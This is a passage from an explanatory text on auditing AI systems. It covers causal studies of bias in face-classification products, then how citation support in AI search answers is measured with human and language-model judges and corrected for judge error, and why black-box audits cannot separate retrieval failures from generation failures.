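Generating faces from scratch makes it possible to vary more than skin tone. Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, built matched sets of artificial faces that they called transects. The authors were at MIT, Caltech and Amazon Web Services, which sells face analysis software itself. They proceeded as follows:

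1. They took a public image generator, which turns a list of numbers into a picture of a face, and had paid annotators rate 5,000 of its faces for skin colour, hair length, age and other attributes.
2. From the ratings they worked out how to change the numbers so that one attribute varied and the others stayed roughly the same.
3. They generated 1,000 sets of eight faces, covering every combination of lighter or darker skin, short or medium-length hair, and male or female appearance.
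4. Annotators rated these faces too, because the generator did not always produce what the researchers intended. The ratings served as the correct answers.
5. After removing unrealistic and ambiguous faces, children and teenagers, they ran gender classifiers on the remaining 5,335 and compared the errors.

The researchers again used substitutes for the commercial classifiers. They trained two of their own so that others could reproduce the results even after the commercial products changed. Before using them, they checked that both made many more errors on darker-skinned women in a re-created set of parliamentary portraits, as the commercial products had.

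On the synthetic faces, that pattern disappeared. Women with short hair had higher error rates than women with longer hair, but changing skin tone made no consistent difference. The researchers then estimated the effect of each attribute with the others held fixed, using a logistic regression:

$$\log \frac{P(\text{error})}{1 - P(\text{error})} = \beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j x_j$$

Here $x_j$ is 1 if a face has attribute $j$ and 0 if it does not, and $\beta_j$ measures how much that attribute raises or lowers the odds of an error. Facial hair, gender, make-up, hair length and age had significant effects, but skin colour had a negligible one. Balakrishnan and colleagues think skin colour seemed to matter in the parliamentary portraits because it is correlated with hair length there. A classifier that relies on hair length would then appear to fail on darker skin.

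The coefficients have this causal meaning only if the regression includes every other attribute that affects the classifiers' errors. The researchers found that it left out earrings, which the annotators had not rated and which the generator tended to add when it turned darker-skinned men into women. Earrings could have helped the classifiers recognise darker-skinned women, the group for which Gender Shades found the most errors, and so concealed an effect of skin tone. The generator also tended to add beards when it lengthened men's hair, which may be why long hair did not seem to raise men's error rates.

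Another reason the result does not rule out racial bias in the classifiers is that darkening a face does not necessarily give it the bone structure of a woman from Senegal or Rwanda, especially when the generator learned mostly from White faces. If the errors come from facial geometry that was rare in the training data, as Buolamwini and Gebru thought possible, an experiment that changes only skin tone would miss them.

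Later researchers sent edited faces to commercial products, and there skin tone did have an effect. Thong, Joniak and Xiang (2023), in *Beyond Skin Tone*, edited 30,000 photographs of celebrities to make the skin lighter or darker. They compared the results with copies that had gone through the same software without a change of colour, so that flaws in the software would not count as effects of skin tone. These are the shares that three products classified correctly:

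| Product | Women, unchanged | Women, darker | Men, unchanged | Men, lighter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 99.7% | 98.8% | 94.8% | 90.7% |
| Microsoft | 99.8% | 99.1% | 95.8% | 92.6% |
| Clarifai | 95.3% | 93.0% | 85.9% | 80.1% |

All three products were more likely to label a face female when its skin was lighter. Darkening the skin lowered accuracy for women by only about 1 to 2 percentage points, but for Amazon and Microsoft that meant three to four times as many errors. The effect is in the same direction as in Gender Shades but much smaller than the 2017 gaps, although these products were newer and celebrity photographs may be easier to classify than parliamentary portraits.

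Features unrelated to race can matter far more. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) reports that DeepFace, an open-source program, correctly classified 68.7% of women whom an image generator had drawn as "happy" but only 11.3% of those drawn as "unhappy". Its accuracy on men never fell below 98.5%. The word "unhappy" may have changed other things in the pictures besides the expression, so this is weaker evidence than a matched set of faces would provide.

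Some controlled experiments do point to race as a cause of errors. Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan (2023), in *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition*, generated 10,200 faces and asked people whether pairs showed the same person. Three research face-recognition models agreed with the human judgments less often for Black and East Asian faces than for White ones. Unlike the recolouring studies, which tested gender classification and changed only the skin, this experiment tested recognition and varied the apparent race of the whole face.

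### Three meanings of "cause"

A cause of the Gender Shades errors can be an input feature, a component of the system or a decision in training. An input feature, such as hair length, is a cause if changing it alone changes the output. A component is a cause if the mistake arises there. A decision in training is a cause if choosing different data or a different design would have prevented the mistake.

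Black-box auditors can investigate input features because they control the inputs, and they don't always need to edit pictures to do so. For *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025) collected 10,318 photographs of consenting people, labelled with details such as hairstyle, pose and lighting. Three face verification models, which check whether two pictures show the same person, were less accurate for people who use the pronouns "she/her", and the researchers traced this to the greater variety of hairstyles in that group. Such an analysis can only account for labelled features.

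Components are harder to examine from outside. A program usually has to find the face in a picture before it can classify it. When Muthukumar ran DEX, standard face detectors missed 35 of the 212 darker-skinned women (16.5%) and 25 of the 296 lighter-skinned women (8.4%). These failures happened before classification, so recolouring faces or adding data to the classifier's training set would be an indirect way to fix them. Muthukumar could count them separately because the detector and the classifier were separate programs under the researcher's control. A customer of a commercial service might notice that it had found no face, but if the detector found the face and cropped it badly, the customer would receive a wrong label that looked like the classifier's mistake.

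Knowing which input feature affects the errors helps a developer choose a repair. The Gender Shades results might suggest adding more darker-skinned women to the training data. Balakrishnan and colleagues would instead add short-haired women and long-haired men of all races, along with more children and possibly older people. But knowing that hair length affects the errors does not show which decision in training caused this. The developer may have collected too few short-haired women, started from a network with the same weakness, or set the threshold between "female" and "male" badly.

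Outside auditors usually have to guess at the cause of a failure. In *Gender Slopes*, Joo and Kärkkäinen (2020) edited faces to look more masculine or feminine and sent them to image-labelling services from Google, Amazon, IBM and Clarifai. The job labels shifted with the apparent gender of the face, in line with real gender differences between occupations such as nurse and scientist. Joo and Kärkkäinen suggested that the services had learned this from gender-skewed images on the web. They found such a skew in image search results for job titles, but they had no access to the companies' training data.

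Researchers with full access to a system can change its training and measure how its errors change. Krishnan, Almadan and Rattani (2020), in *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups*, trained five networks of different designs on a dataset with a fairly even mix of seven racial groups. Every network was least accurate on Black women, so neither a single faulty design nor a simple shortage of Black faces explains the gap. They also compared the positions of 68 points on each face and found that Black women's facial proportions tended to differ from those of other women and resemble those of Black men. They suggest that this explains the errors, which fits the warning in Gender Shades about facial geometry, but they did not test the explanation by altering the proportions of faces.

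They then trained four of the networks on a second dataset, in which 59% of the faces were male, and concluded that a skewed dataset makes the disparities worse. Their figures support this for gender but not for race among women. The average gap between men and women grew from 7 to 18 percentage points, while the gap between White and Black women stayed at around 10. On one network, ResNet-50, accuracy fell from 80.3% to 58.3% for Black women and from 89.9% to 68.3% for White women. The second dataset was also about an eighth the size of the first, which may explain part of the growth in the gender gap. Separating the effect of size from that of the share of men would require training on datasets of the same size with different shares of men. No outsider could do this for the products in Gender Shades, whose makers did not mention in their documentation what data they had trained on.

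## Auditing an AI search system: claims, citations and judges

Every portrait in the Gender Shades test set had a gender label before any product classified it, so scoring meant comparing the product's answer with the label. An AI search system writes new text that nobody can label in advance. An auditor has to divide the text into claims and find the source the system cites for each one. The unit of measurement is a claim paired with its source, and a person or a program has to judge whether the source supports the claim.

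Whether a cited source supports a claim is a separate question from whether the claim is true. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study that the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC ran with other public broadcasters, describes an answer about bird flu in which Microsoft's Copilot said a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford and linked to a BBC article from 2006. The link was relevant, but the claim was almost 20 years out of date. A model can also add a correct fact from its parametric knowledge and cite a page that never mentions it, which makes the claim true but unsupported. Support is usually easier to check than truth, because the auditor only has to read the cited source.

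### An audit of claims that cite videos

Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello (2026), in *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which can find YouTube videos and cite them in its answers. Users can search a web page for a phrase in seconds, but checking a video may mean watching all of it, so few are likely to notice an unsupported claim. The audit had four steps:

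1. The researchers sent Gemini 2,109 questions, of which 1,000 were about health, 109 about finance and 1,000 about general knowledge. They asked for claims supported by YouTube videos.
2. They extracted each claim and its video link from the data that came back with the answer. They dropped claims shorter than 60 characters, claims that cited more than one video, and claims whose video details they could not retrieve. This left 11,943 pairs.
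3. They made their own transcript of each video with Whisper, a speech-recognition model, and collected the title, description and upload date.
4. They gave each claim and this evidence to three language models from different companies, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.2, which acted as judges.

The researchers needed their own transcripts because they could not see what Gemini 2.5 Pro had taken from a video, or whether it had processed the video at all. They tested whether the video supported the claim, which is what a citation implies to a user.

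Each judge labelled a claim "supported" or chose one of six kinds of failure. Three of these were common. A "contradicted" claim conflicts with the video, an "overstated" claim turns "some" into "all" or "might" into "is", and an "unverifiable" claim adds a specific detail, such as a number or a name, that isn't in the evidence. The judges could use the rest of Gemini's answer only to work out what words like "it" referred to.

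Depending on the subject, Gemini 3 Flash rejected 3.8% to 6.0% of claims, Grok rejected 3.7% to 6.5%, and GPT-5.2 rejected 12.2% to 18.7%. All three rejected general-knowledge claims most often. Rejected claims tended to share less vocabulary with the video's text, but the researchers could not tell which stage of the system had failed.

Sampling error is small here, but replacing Gemini 3 Flash with GPT-5.2 triples the result. For the 4,080 general-knowledge claims, the formula used for Gender Shades gives a margin of about 0.7 percentage points around Gemini 3 Flash's 6.0%. The true margin is somewhat wider because several claims often come from one answer.

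### Why one judge rejected three times as many claims

Multiplying each judge's rejection rate by its mix of labels shows where the difference comes from. These are shares of all general-knowledge claims:

| Label | Gemini 3 Flash | Grok 4.1 Fast | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unverifiable | 4.2% | 4.9% | 5.7% |
| Contradicted | 1.1% | 0.9% | 1.7% |
| Overstated | 0.4% | 0.7% | 11.3% |
| Other failures | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
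| All unsupported | 6.0% | 6.5% | 18.7% |

Without the "overstated" row, the judges' totals would be 5.6%, 5.7% and 7.4%. They found similar numbers of invented details and contradictions, but GPT-5.2 flagged many more overstatements. Whether a summary that drops a "may" has failed depends partly on how much precision the reader needs, and the omission probably matters more for a drug's side effects than for the plot of a film.

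The three judges gave the same yes-or-no verdict on 85.0% of the general-knowledge claims. GPT-5.2 accepted only 81.3% of all the general-knowledge claims, so the judges must have unanimously rejected at least 3.7%.

The labels are less reliable than the yes-or-no verdicts. A video about autism gave 19% as the share of people in a particular subtype, and Gemini's answer cited it for "about 14%". That is a contradiction, but GPT-5.2 labelled the claim overstated and Grok labelled it unverifiable. Another video explained that nail abnormalities in a genetic disorder become less frequent from the thumb to the other fingers, but Gemini wrote that they become less severe. Gemini 3 Flash labelled this claim overstated, GPT-5.2 unverifiable and Grok supported.

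### Letting a judge watch the video

A transcript leaves out charts, captions and demonstrations, so a judge that reads only text may reject a claim that the video supports. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello tested this by giving Gemini 3 Flash both the text and the videos for 1,028 claims, half of them supported and half unsupported according to the text. Technical errors removed 31 claims, and the judge accepted 624 of the remaining 997 (62.6%).

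The share of supported claims in Gemini's answers is much higher than 62.6%, because the researchers deliberately filled half the sample with claims that the text did not support. The text supported about 499 claims, and the useful figure is the increase of about 125 over that number, which equals a quarter of the claims that the text did not support.

It would be tempting to reduce the audit's error rates by a quarter, but 125 is a net figure. Suppose that the videos rescued 135 claims and made the judge reject 10 that it would have accepted from the text. The videos would then have rescued 27% of the unsupported claims and sunk 2% of the supported ones. In the full set of general-knowledge claims, where about 94% passed on the text, a reported 6.0% would become

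$$0.06 \times 0.73 + 0.94 \times 0.02 \approx 6.3\%$$

The error rate would be slightly higher than before, even though the videos cleared far more claims in the sample than they showed to be wrong. To correct the error rate, an auditor needs both numbers or a random sample of claims.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

A judge is itself a classifier with an error rate, so the researchers compared the three models with people. One annotator labelled 101 claims, chosen so that Gemini 3 Flash had rejected about half of them:

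| | Unsupported, according to the annotator | Supported, according to the annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash rejected (51) | 46 | 5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash accepted (50) | 0 | 50 |

These counts make it possible to estimate the true rate of unsupported claims in the whole dataset. Let $r$ be the share of claims the judge rejects, $v$ the share of rejected claims that really are unsupported, and $m$ the share of accepted claims that are unsupported. The true rate is

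$$t = r\,v + (1-r)\,m$$

The sample gives $v = 46/51$, or about 90%. It contains no missed errors, but as with Microsoft's perfect score on lighter-skinned men, the true rate could still be above zero. With only 50 accepted claims checked, $m$ could be as high as about 5.8%. For a reported rate of 6%, the two ends of the range are

$$0.06 \times 0.90 + 0.94 \times 0 \approx 5.4\%$$

$$0.06 \times 0.90 + 0.94 \times 0.058 \approx 10.9\%$$

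If the reported rate is 6%, the true rate could therefore be anywhere from roughly 5% to 11%. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the accepted claims, which are so numerous that even a low miss rate adds many errors. Checking more rejected claims would barely narrow the range, but checking 300 accepted claims and finding no errors would lower the upper end to about 6.4%.

Researchers often use a different correction, which epidemiologists developed for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for language models that act as judges. It uses the judge's sensitivity $s$, here the share of unsupported claims that it rejects, and its false-alarm rate $f$, the share of supported claims that it rejects:

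$$t = \frac{r - f}{s - f}$$

The correction matters most when errors are rare, because false alarms can then outnumber real errors. Lee and colleagues give the example of a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. If a system scored by such a judge were wrong 6% of the time, its measured error rate would be 13.6%.

Putting the raw numbers from the human-checked sample into this formula gives an impossible result. The judge rejected all 46 unsupported claims and 5 of the 55 supported ones, so $s$ and $f$ appear to be 100% and 9.1%. With $r$ at 6%, the corrected share of unsupported claims is minus 3.4%.

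The formula fails because the researchers chose a sample in which half the claims were rejected, whereas the judge rejected only 6% of the general-knowledge claims. Every false alarm is a rejected claim, so the sample contained far too many false alarms. Out of 1,000 general-knowledge claims, the judge would reject 60, about six of them wrongly. If it accepted the other 940 correctly, its false-alarm rate would be 6 in 946, or 0.6%, about a fifteenth of the rate in the sample.

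The sensitivity estimate is wrong in the opposite direction. Up to 55 of the 940 accepted claims could be unsupported without contradicting the sample. If 55 were, the judge would have caught only 54 of 109 unsupported claims, about half, even though it missed none of the 46 in the sample. The formula can correct for a sample with too many wrong answers only if the judge's error rates are the same in the sample as in the full dataset, and choosing claims by the judge's verdicts makes those rates differ.

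All this treats one annotator's opinion as the truth. The other annotator labelled 102 claims, also balanced on Gemini 3 Flash's verdicts, and agreed with every judge less often:

| Judge | Agreement with the annotator above | Agreement with the other annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.0% | 90.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.1% | 82.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 90.1% | 80.4% |

GPT-5.2 rejected 12 claims that the other annotator considered supported. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello attribute this to the model's strictness about exaggeration. Grok erred mostly in the other direction, accepting 14 claims that the same annotator considered unsupported.

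Gemini 3 Flash disagreed with the other annotator on ten claims. The correction to the estimated error rate depends on how many of those ten Gemini had accepted. Each miss among about 50 accepted claims represents about 2% of the accepted claims in the dataset, so two misses would add nearly 4 percentage points to the estimate.

The annotators also disagreed with each other on 6 of the 49 claims that both labelled. Gemini 3 Flash therefore agreed with each annotator about as often as they agreed with each other. A bigger sample would reduce the statistical uncertainty but would not settle how much exaggeration makes a claim unsupported.

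### Journalists as judges

The EBU study used people throughout. Twenty-two public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 questions that audiences had searched for, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?". They collected the answers between 24 May and 10 June 2025. In all, 271 journalists reviewed 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written each one.

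The journalists rated each answer on accuracy, sourcing, the separation of opinion from fact, the context it gave, and whether it wrongly attributed opinions to their own organisation. For each criterion, they recorded no issues, some issues or significant issues. An accuracy issue was significant if it could materially mislead the reader. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of answers, and an issue of any kind in 81%.

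The 45% averages four very different assistants. Without Gemini, the figure would be about 34%. The last column below covers factual accuracy apart from direct quotations, which the journalists rated separately:

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Sourcing | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% |

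Gemini had by far the most problems with sourcing but the fewest with factual accuracy, so its rank in an audit that measured only one of these would have depended on which one it was.

Part of Gemini's sourcing problem may come from how the broadcasters asked their questions. Each broadcaster began its questions with an instruction to use its own material, such as "Use NPR sources where possible." In 54% of its answers, Gemini made sourcing claims that were wrong or that a reader could not verify, often by crediting the broadcaster without linking to it. The EBU suggests that Gemini may have been following the instruction in words only. People who ask without such an instruction might see these problems less often. In one respect, however, the test was easier than normal use for all four assistants, because broadcasters that normally block AI companies from reading their sites lifted the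 blocks while they collected answers.

The choice of questions also affected the result. Excluding sourcing problems, journalists found significant issues in 48% of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war, but in only 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. A list with more questions like the second would have given a lower overall figure, just as a test set with fewer darker-skinned women made the products in Gender Shades look more accurate.

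Journalists can notice problems that a comparison of claims with sources would miss. Perplexity, for example, based part of an answer about Tesla's unpopularity on a satirical column without saying that it was satire. The column contained what Perplexity took from it, so a judge that checked only for support might have accepted that part of the answer.

Human judges also make mistakes. The broadcasters' project teams reviewed every significant issue that a journalist had recorded, to make sure that the evidence was clear and the category correct. This kind of review removes false alarms but does little to find significant issues that a journalist missed. The broadcasters also had an interest in the result, since they were evaluating how AI companies use their work while calling for regulators to act.

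The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024. Among the BBC's own answers, the share with a significant issue fell from 51% in that test to 37% in the later one. The improvement is too large to be chance, but the two rounds used different questions, and the later one probably included fewer fast-moving stories. The later round also switched from paid to free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity.

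### Scoring research agents

A research agent runs many searches and writes a long report from what it finds. In *DeepTRACE* (2025), Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues audited five such agents and four ordinary AI search products from OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Perplexity and You.com. They used 303 questions, 168 from a website about public controversies and 135 from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology.

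GPT-5 divided each answer into statements and set aside those that did not help answer the question. The researchers then built two tables for each answer, with a row for every statement and a column for every source. The citation table $C$ has a 1 where the statement cites the source. The support table $F$ has a 1 where the source supports the statement, according to GPT-5. Two of the resulting scores are

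$$\text{citation accuracy} = \frac{\sum_{ij} C_{ij} F_{ij}}{\sum_{ij} C_{ij}}$$

$$\text{unsupported statements} = \frac{\text{relevant statements that no listed source supports}}{\text{relevant statements}}$$

The paper illustrates these with an answer that has six relevant statements and seven citations. One statement has no supporting source, so 17% of the statements are unsupported. Three citations point to a source that does not support the statement it is cited for, so 43% of the citations are wrong. The two figures differ partly because a statement can cite the wrong source while another listed source supports it.

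In August 2025 the share of unsupported statements ranged from 12.5% for GPT-5's deep research mode to 97.5% for Perplexity's. Perplexity's figure is hard to reconcile with its citation accuracy of 58.0%. Its answers averaged about six citations and about 30 statements, of which about seven were relevant. At 58% accuracy, a typical answer contained three or four accurate citations. But if 97.5% of the relevant statements had no support, fewer than one answer in five contained even one supported relevant statement. Unless the two averages cover different sets of answers, most of the accurate citations must have belonged to statements that GPT-5 had judged irrelevant. Either way, the 97.5% depends heavily on which statements GPT-5 considered relevant.

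The researchers' software could not read the pages at about 15% of the web addresses, often because of a paywall. The researchers left these sources out, so a statement supported only by a paywalled article would count as unsupported.

GPT-5 judged whether a source supported a claim about 80,000 times, and people checked 100 of those judgments. The correlation between GPT-5's judgments and theirs was 0.62, which the researchers call moderate. If half the claim-source pairs were supported and GPT-5 erred equally in both directions, it would have agreed with people on about 81% of pairs. But the correlation does not show how often GPT-5 wrongly found support or wrongly denied it, so readers cannot use it to correct the published percentages.

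The direction of the errors matters because a statement needs only one supporting source. Suppose GPT-5 wrongly found support in one of every 200 pairs, at random. You.com's research agent listed 57 sources per answer on average, so about a quarter of its unsupported statements would pass by mistake. Microsoft's listed fewer than four, so about 2% would pass. An agent could therefore improve its score just by listing more sources.

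### Why the percentages cannot be ranked

All three audits tested a Google product with "Gemini" in its name:

| | Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello | EBU | Narayanan Venkit and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Gemini 2.5 Pro, asked to cite videos | Free Gemini app, with 2.5 Flash | Gemini Deep Research |
| Questions | Health, finance, general knowledge | News | Public controversies, expert research |
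| Unit | A claim and the one video it cites | A whole answer | A relevant statement and all listed sources |
| Judge | Three language models | Journalists | GPT-5 |
| Failures | 3.7% to 18.7% | 76% | 53.6% |

The unit alone can account for a large difference. If a share $e$ of claims is unsupported and an answer contains $k$ of them, the chance that at least one is unsupported is

$$1-(1-e)^k$$

if the errors are independent. The video audit kept about four claims for each general-knowledge question. At Gemini 3 Flash's 6.0%, about 22% of answers would contain an unsupported claim, and at GPT-5.2's 18.7%, about 56% would. Errors probably cluster in certain answers, which would lower both figures, but counting by answer would still give a much higher percentage than counting by claim.

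The EBU study and the video audit also treat answers without links differently. The EBU study counted missing sources as a significant issue, and 42% of the Gemini answers it assessed had no direct link. The video audit left claims without links out of its dataset. A system that stopped citing sources for its weakest claims would therefore score better in the video audit and worse with the EBU study's journalists.

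Results for one product do not carry over to another from the same company. In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026) sent 11,500 queries to Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, and to Gemini 2.5 Flash. When both returned sources, on average only 11% of the web addresses across the two lists appeared in both. AI Overviews also varied more between two runs of the same query than ordinary search results did.

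To rank systems fairly, auditors need to ask each one the same questions at about the same time and use the same rules for counting. They also need to check the judge's errors separately on each system. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that applying one correction to several models can reverse a comparison while making the result look precise.

For example, suppose 8% of system A's claims and 6% of system B's are unsupported, and the judge catches them all. It also wrongly marks 1% of A's supported claims and 6% of B's as unsupported, perhaps because B paraphrases its sources more freely. The measured rates would be about 9% for A and 12% for B, and applying the same correction to both would leave them in the wrong order. This is a risk in DeepTRACE, which used one check of 100 pairs for nine systems.

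### Audits in 2026

The products in these audits change faster than the studies can be repeated. The free version of ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o when the broadcasters collected its answers and on GPT-5 by the time they published. In its press release, the EBU (2025) called independent monitoring essential and said the partners were looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. But in July 2026 it was still citing the October 2025 figures, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). In Britain, the fact-checking charity Full Fact has started a series of reports on chatbots with *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*.

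Other auditors have examined the sources rather than the claims. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They ran the text of the cited pages through Pangram, a detector of AI-generated writing, which classified about 16% of the distinct sources as AI-generated. Pangram is a judge too, so its errors affect that figure. An AI-generated page can be accurate, but if it contains an invented fact, an answer that repeats the fact and cites the page will pass a test of whether the source supports the claim.

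## Why wrong answers do not show whether retrieval or generation failed

An auditor can establish that a claim lacks support without learning whether the search or the language model failed. A bigger sample or a better judge would not fix this, because a black-box auditor never sees what the search passes to the language model.

### Two systems with identical answers

In its simplest form, an AI search system is

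$$A = G(q, R(q))$$

where $R(q)$ stands for the passages that the retriever $R$ selects for the question $q$, and $G$ is the generator that writes the answer $A$. The auditor sees $q$ and $A$ but not $R(q)$.

A quantity is identifiable if the available observations determine its value. We can show that the failing stage is not identifiable by finding two systems that give the same answers but fail at different stages.

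Retrieval and generation failures can produce the same wrong answer to a single question. One company's search engine might find only pages about Claude Shannon's childhood in Gaylord, Michigan, while another's might find a full biography that its model misreads. Both products would then wrongly give Gaylord as his birthplace.

The same can be true of every question at once. Take any system with a faulty retriever $R_1$ and a generator $G_1$. Now imagine another system whose retriever $R_2$ always finds sufficient passages, and whose generator follows the rule

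$$G_2(q, z) = G_1(q, R_1(q)) \quad \text{for any passages } z$$

This generator, $G_2$, ignores its passages and writes whatever the original system would have written. The two systems give the same answer to every question, but every error of the new system is a generation failure. If the answers vary from run to run, $G_2$ can draw them with the same probabilities as the original system, so an auditor cannot tell the systems apart by repeating a question either.

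Models sometimes answer from parametric knowledge instead of the retrieved passages. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) considers a retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system that retrieves a page repeating the myth that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. A model that repeats the myth may be faithfully following the page, while one that rejects it may have detected the error or may have ignored the page and used its parametric knowledge. A model can therefore answer correctly after retrieval fails, or wrongly after it succeeds.

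An auditor can use the answers to rule out some of these possibilities, but only by making assumptions about how real retrievers and models behave.

### The same error rate from different failures

Let $m$ be the share of questions for which retrieval fails, $a$ the error rate on those questions, and $b$ the error rate on the rest. The overall error rate is

$$e = m\,a + (1-m)\,b$$

An audit measures $e$ and leaves the other three unknown. Very different values can produce the same total:

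| | Mostly retrieval | Mostly generation |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval failure rate, $m$ | 10% | 1% |
| Error rate when retrieval fails, $a$ | 90% | 90% |
| Error rate when retrieval succeeds, $b$ | 1.1% | 9.2% |
| Wrong answers per 1,000 after a retrieval failure | 90 | 9 |
| Wrong answers per 1,000 with sufficient passages | 10 | 91 |
| Overall error rate, $e$ | 10% | 10% |

Retrieval accounts for nine in ten errors in the left column and about one in eleven in the right. If perfect retrieval brought every question down to the error rate $b$, the total error rate would fall from 10% to 1.1% in the left column, but only to 9.2% in the right.

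Even an auditor who knew that $a$ was exactly 90% could conclude only that $m$ is between zero and 11%. Retrieval could still account for none of the errors, all of them, or any share in between.

In practice $a$ varies a lot between models and tests. Chen and colleagues gave models misleading passages, a severe kind of retrieval failure. In an ordinary RAG set-up, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 37% of the questions wrongly and Claude Haiku 21%, though Gemini had written the misleading passages, which may account for part of the difference. In a harsher test, with passages that asserted common misconceptions, the error rate was 85%. An overall error rate of 10% means that retrieval fails on at most 12% of questions if $a$ is 85%, but it could fail on almost half of them if $a$ is 21%.

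Asking more questions of the same kind only makes $e$ more precise. The margin of error around 10% is just under 2 percentage points with 1,000 questions and 0.06 with a million. But both columns of the table predict 10%, so each additional answer fits both explanations equally well. An auditor who thought the two explanations equally likely at the start would still think so after a million questions.

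Splitting the results by topic, as Gender Shades split its results by group, does not help either. Each topic adds one measured error rate but three unknowns, $m$, $a$ and $b$, so ten topics give ten equations with thirty unknowns. Even if $a$ and $b$ were the same for every topic, the ten equations would still have twelve unknowns.

An auditor who knew both $a$ and $b$ could calculate the rate of retrieval failure:

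$$m = \frac{e-b}{a-b}$$

This has the same form as the correction for a judge's mistakes. But estimating $a$ and $b$ requires checking a sample of the passages the system gave the model, and a black-box auditor does not have those passages.

### Direct and indirect effects

A similar problem arises in mediation analysis, which studies how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, uses the example of a contraceptive pill suspected of causing blood clots. The pill also prevents pregnancies, which make clots more likely. A randomised trial can measure the pill's total effect on clots without recording any pregnancies. But to find out how the pill affects clots other than by preventing pregnancy, researchers need to know who became pregnant.

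In AI search, the passages are the mediator. Suppose an auditor asks the same questions about famous scientists and obscure ones, and the error rate is 20 percentage points higher for the obscure ones. The search engine may find worse pages about them, which is an indirect effect through the passages. The model may also know less about them and misread good pages more often, which is a direct effect. If $m$, $a$ and $b$ are the rates for famous scientists and $m'$, $a'$ and $b'$ those for obscure ones, the difference splits into

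$$e' - e = \underbrace{(m'-m)(a'-b')}_{\text{through the passages}} + \underbrace{m(a'-a) + (1-m)(b'-b)}_{\text{by other routes}}$$

The auditor can measure the left side, but every term on the right contains a rate that depends on seeing the passages.

*Causal Inference with Hidden Mediators* (Ghassami, Yang and colleagues, 2021) shows that two imperfect measurements of a hidden mediator can sometimes take its place. Given the recorded background variables, one measurement must add no information about the outcome beyond what the cause and the mediator provide, and the other must depend on the cause only through the mediator. The measurements must also vary enough to reflect the variation in the mediator. If they don't, researchers may only be able to find upper and lower bounds on the direct and indirect effects, which *Partial Identification of Causal Effects Using Proxy Variables* (2023)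 derives.

A citation may not work as either measurement, even though it seems to show which page the model worked from. If the system picks the citation to suit an answer it has already written, the citation depends on the answer and cannot serve as the first measurement. If the system picks it because the page's title resembles the question, the citation depends directly on the question and cannot serve as the second.

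### The regression in the Gemini audit

Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello looked for patterns in the claims that their judges had rejected. They computed several features of each claim, two of which turned out to matter most:

- Noun overlap is the share of the claim's noun phrases that appear word for word in the video's transcript, title or description.
- Transcript similarity measures closeness in meaning. A language model converts the claim and each 300-word stretch of the transcript into lists of numbers, and the score comes from the stretch that matches best.

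They then fitted nine logistic regressions, one for each combination of judge and topic, to see which features were associated with unsupported claims. The coefficient for noun overlap ranged from −1.6 to −3.1, so, other things being equal, the odds of being unsupported were 5 to 21 times as high for a claim with none of its noun phrases in the video's text as for a claim with all of them there. The coefficient for transcript similarity ranged from −2.1 to −11.6, so an increase of 0.1 in the score reduced the odds by 19% to 69%. Longer claims were unsupported more often, while similarity to the video's title had no consistent effect.

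Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello think this pattern fits a model that adds details from parametric knowledge or paraphrases too freely, though they stress that the analysis is correlational. The pattern fits bad retrieval just as well. Suppose Gemini cited a video for the claim that regulators approved a drug in 2014. If the video is about a different drug, the claim will share few words and little meaning with the transcript. If the video is about the right drug but never mentions its approval, and Gemini supplied the year from memory, the claim will also contain words and meaning missing from the transcript.

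Similarity does not reliably show whether retrieval or generation failed. Extremely low similarity may point to an irrelevant video, because a change of subject alters a sentence more than one invented date does. But similarity can also be low when a model invents an entire claim while working from a good video, which is a generation failure. Retrieval can also fail when similarity is high, because a video on the right subject can lack the fact the answer needed.

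The regression is also partly circular. The judges decided whether each claim matched the video's text, and the two strongest features measure how well the claim matches that same text. Some association between these features and the judges' decisions would therefore appear whether retrieval or generation had failed.

The researchers acknowledge that they cannot "disentangle retrieval failures (citing an irrelevant video) from generation failures", by which they mean unfaithful claims based on a relevant video. But if a retrieval failure means citing an irrelevant video, one could object that an auditor can detect one by watching the video.

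### What checking the cited source can show

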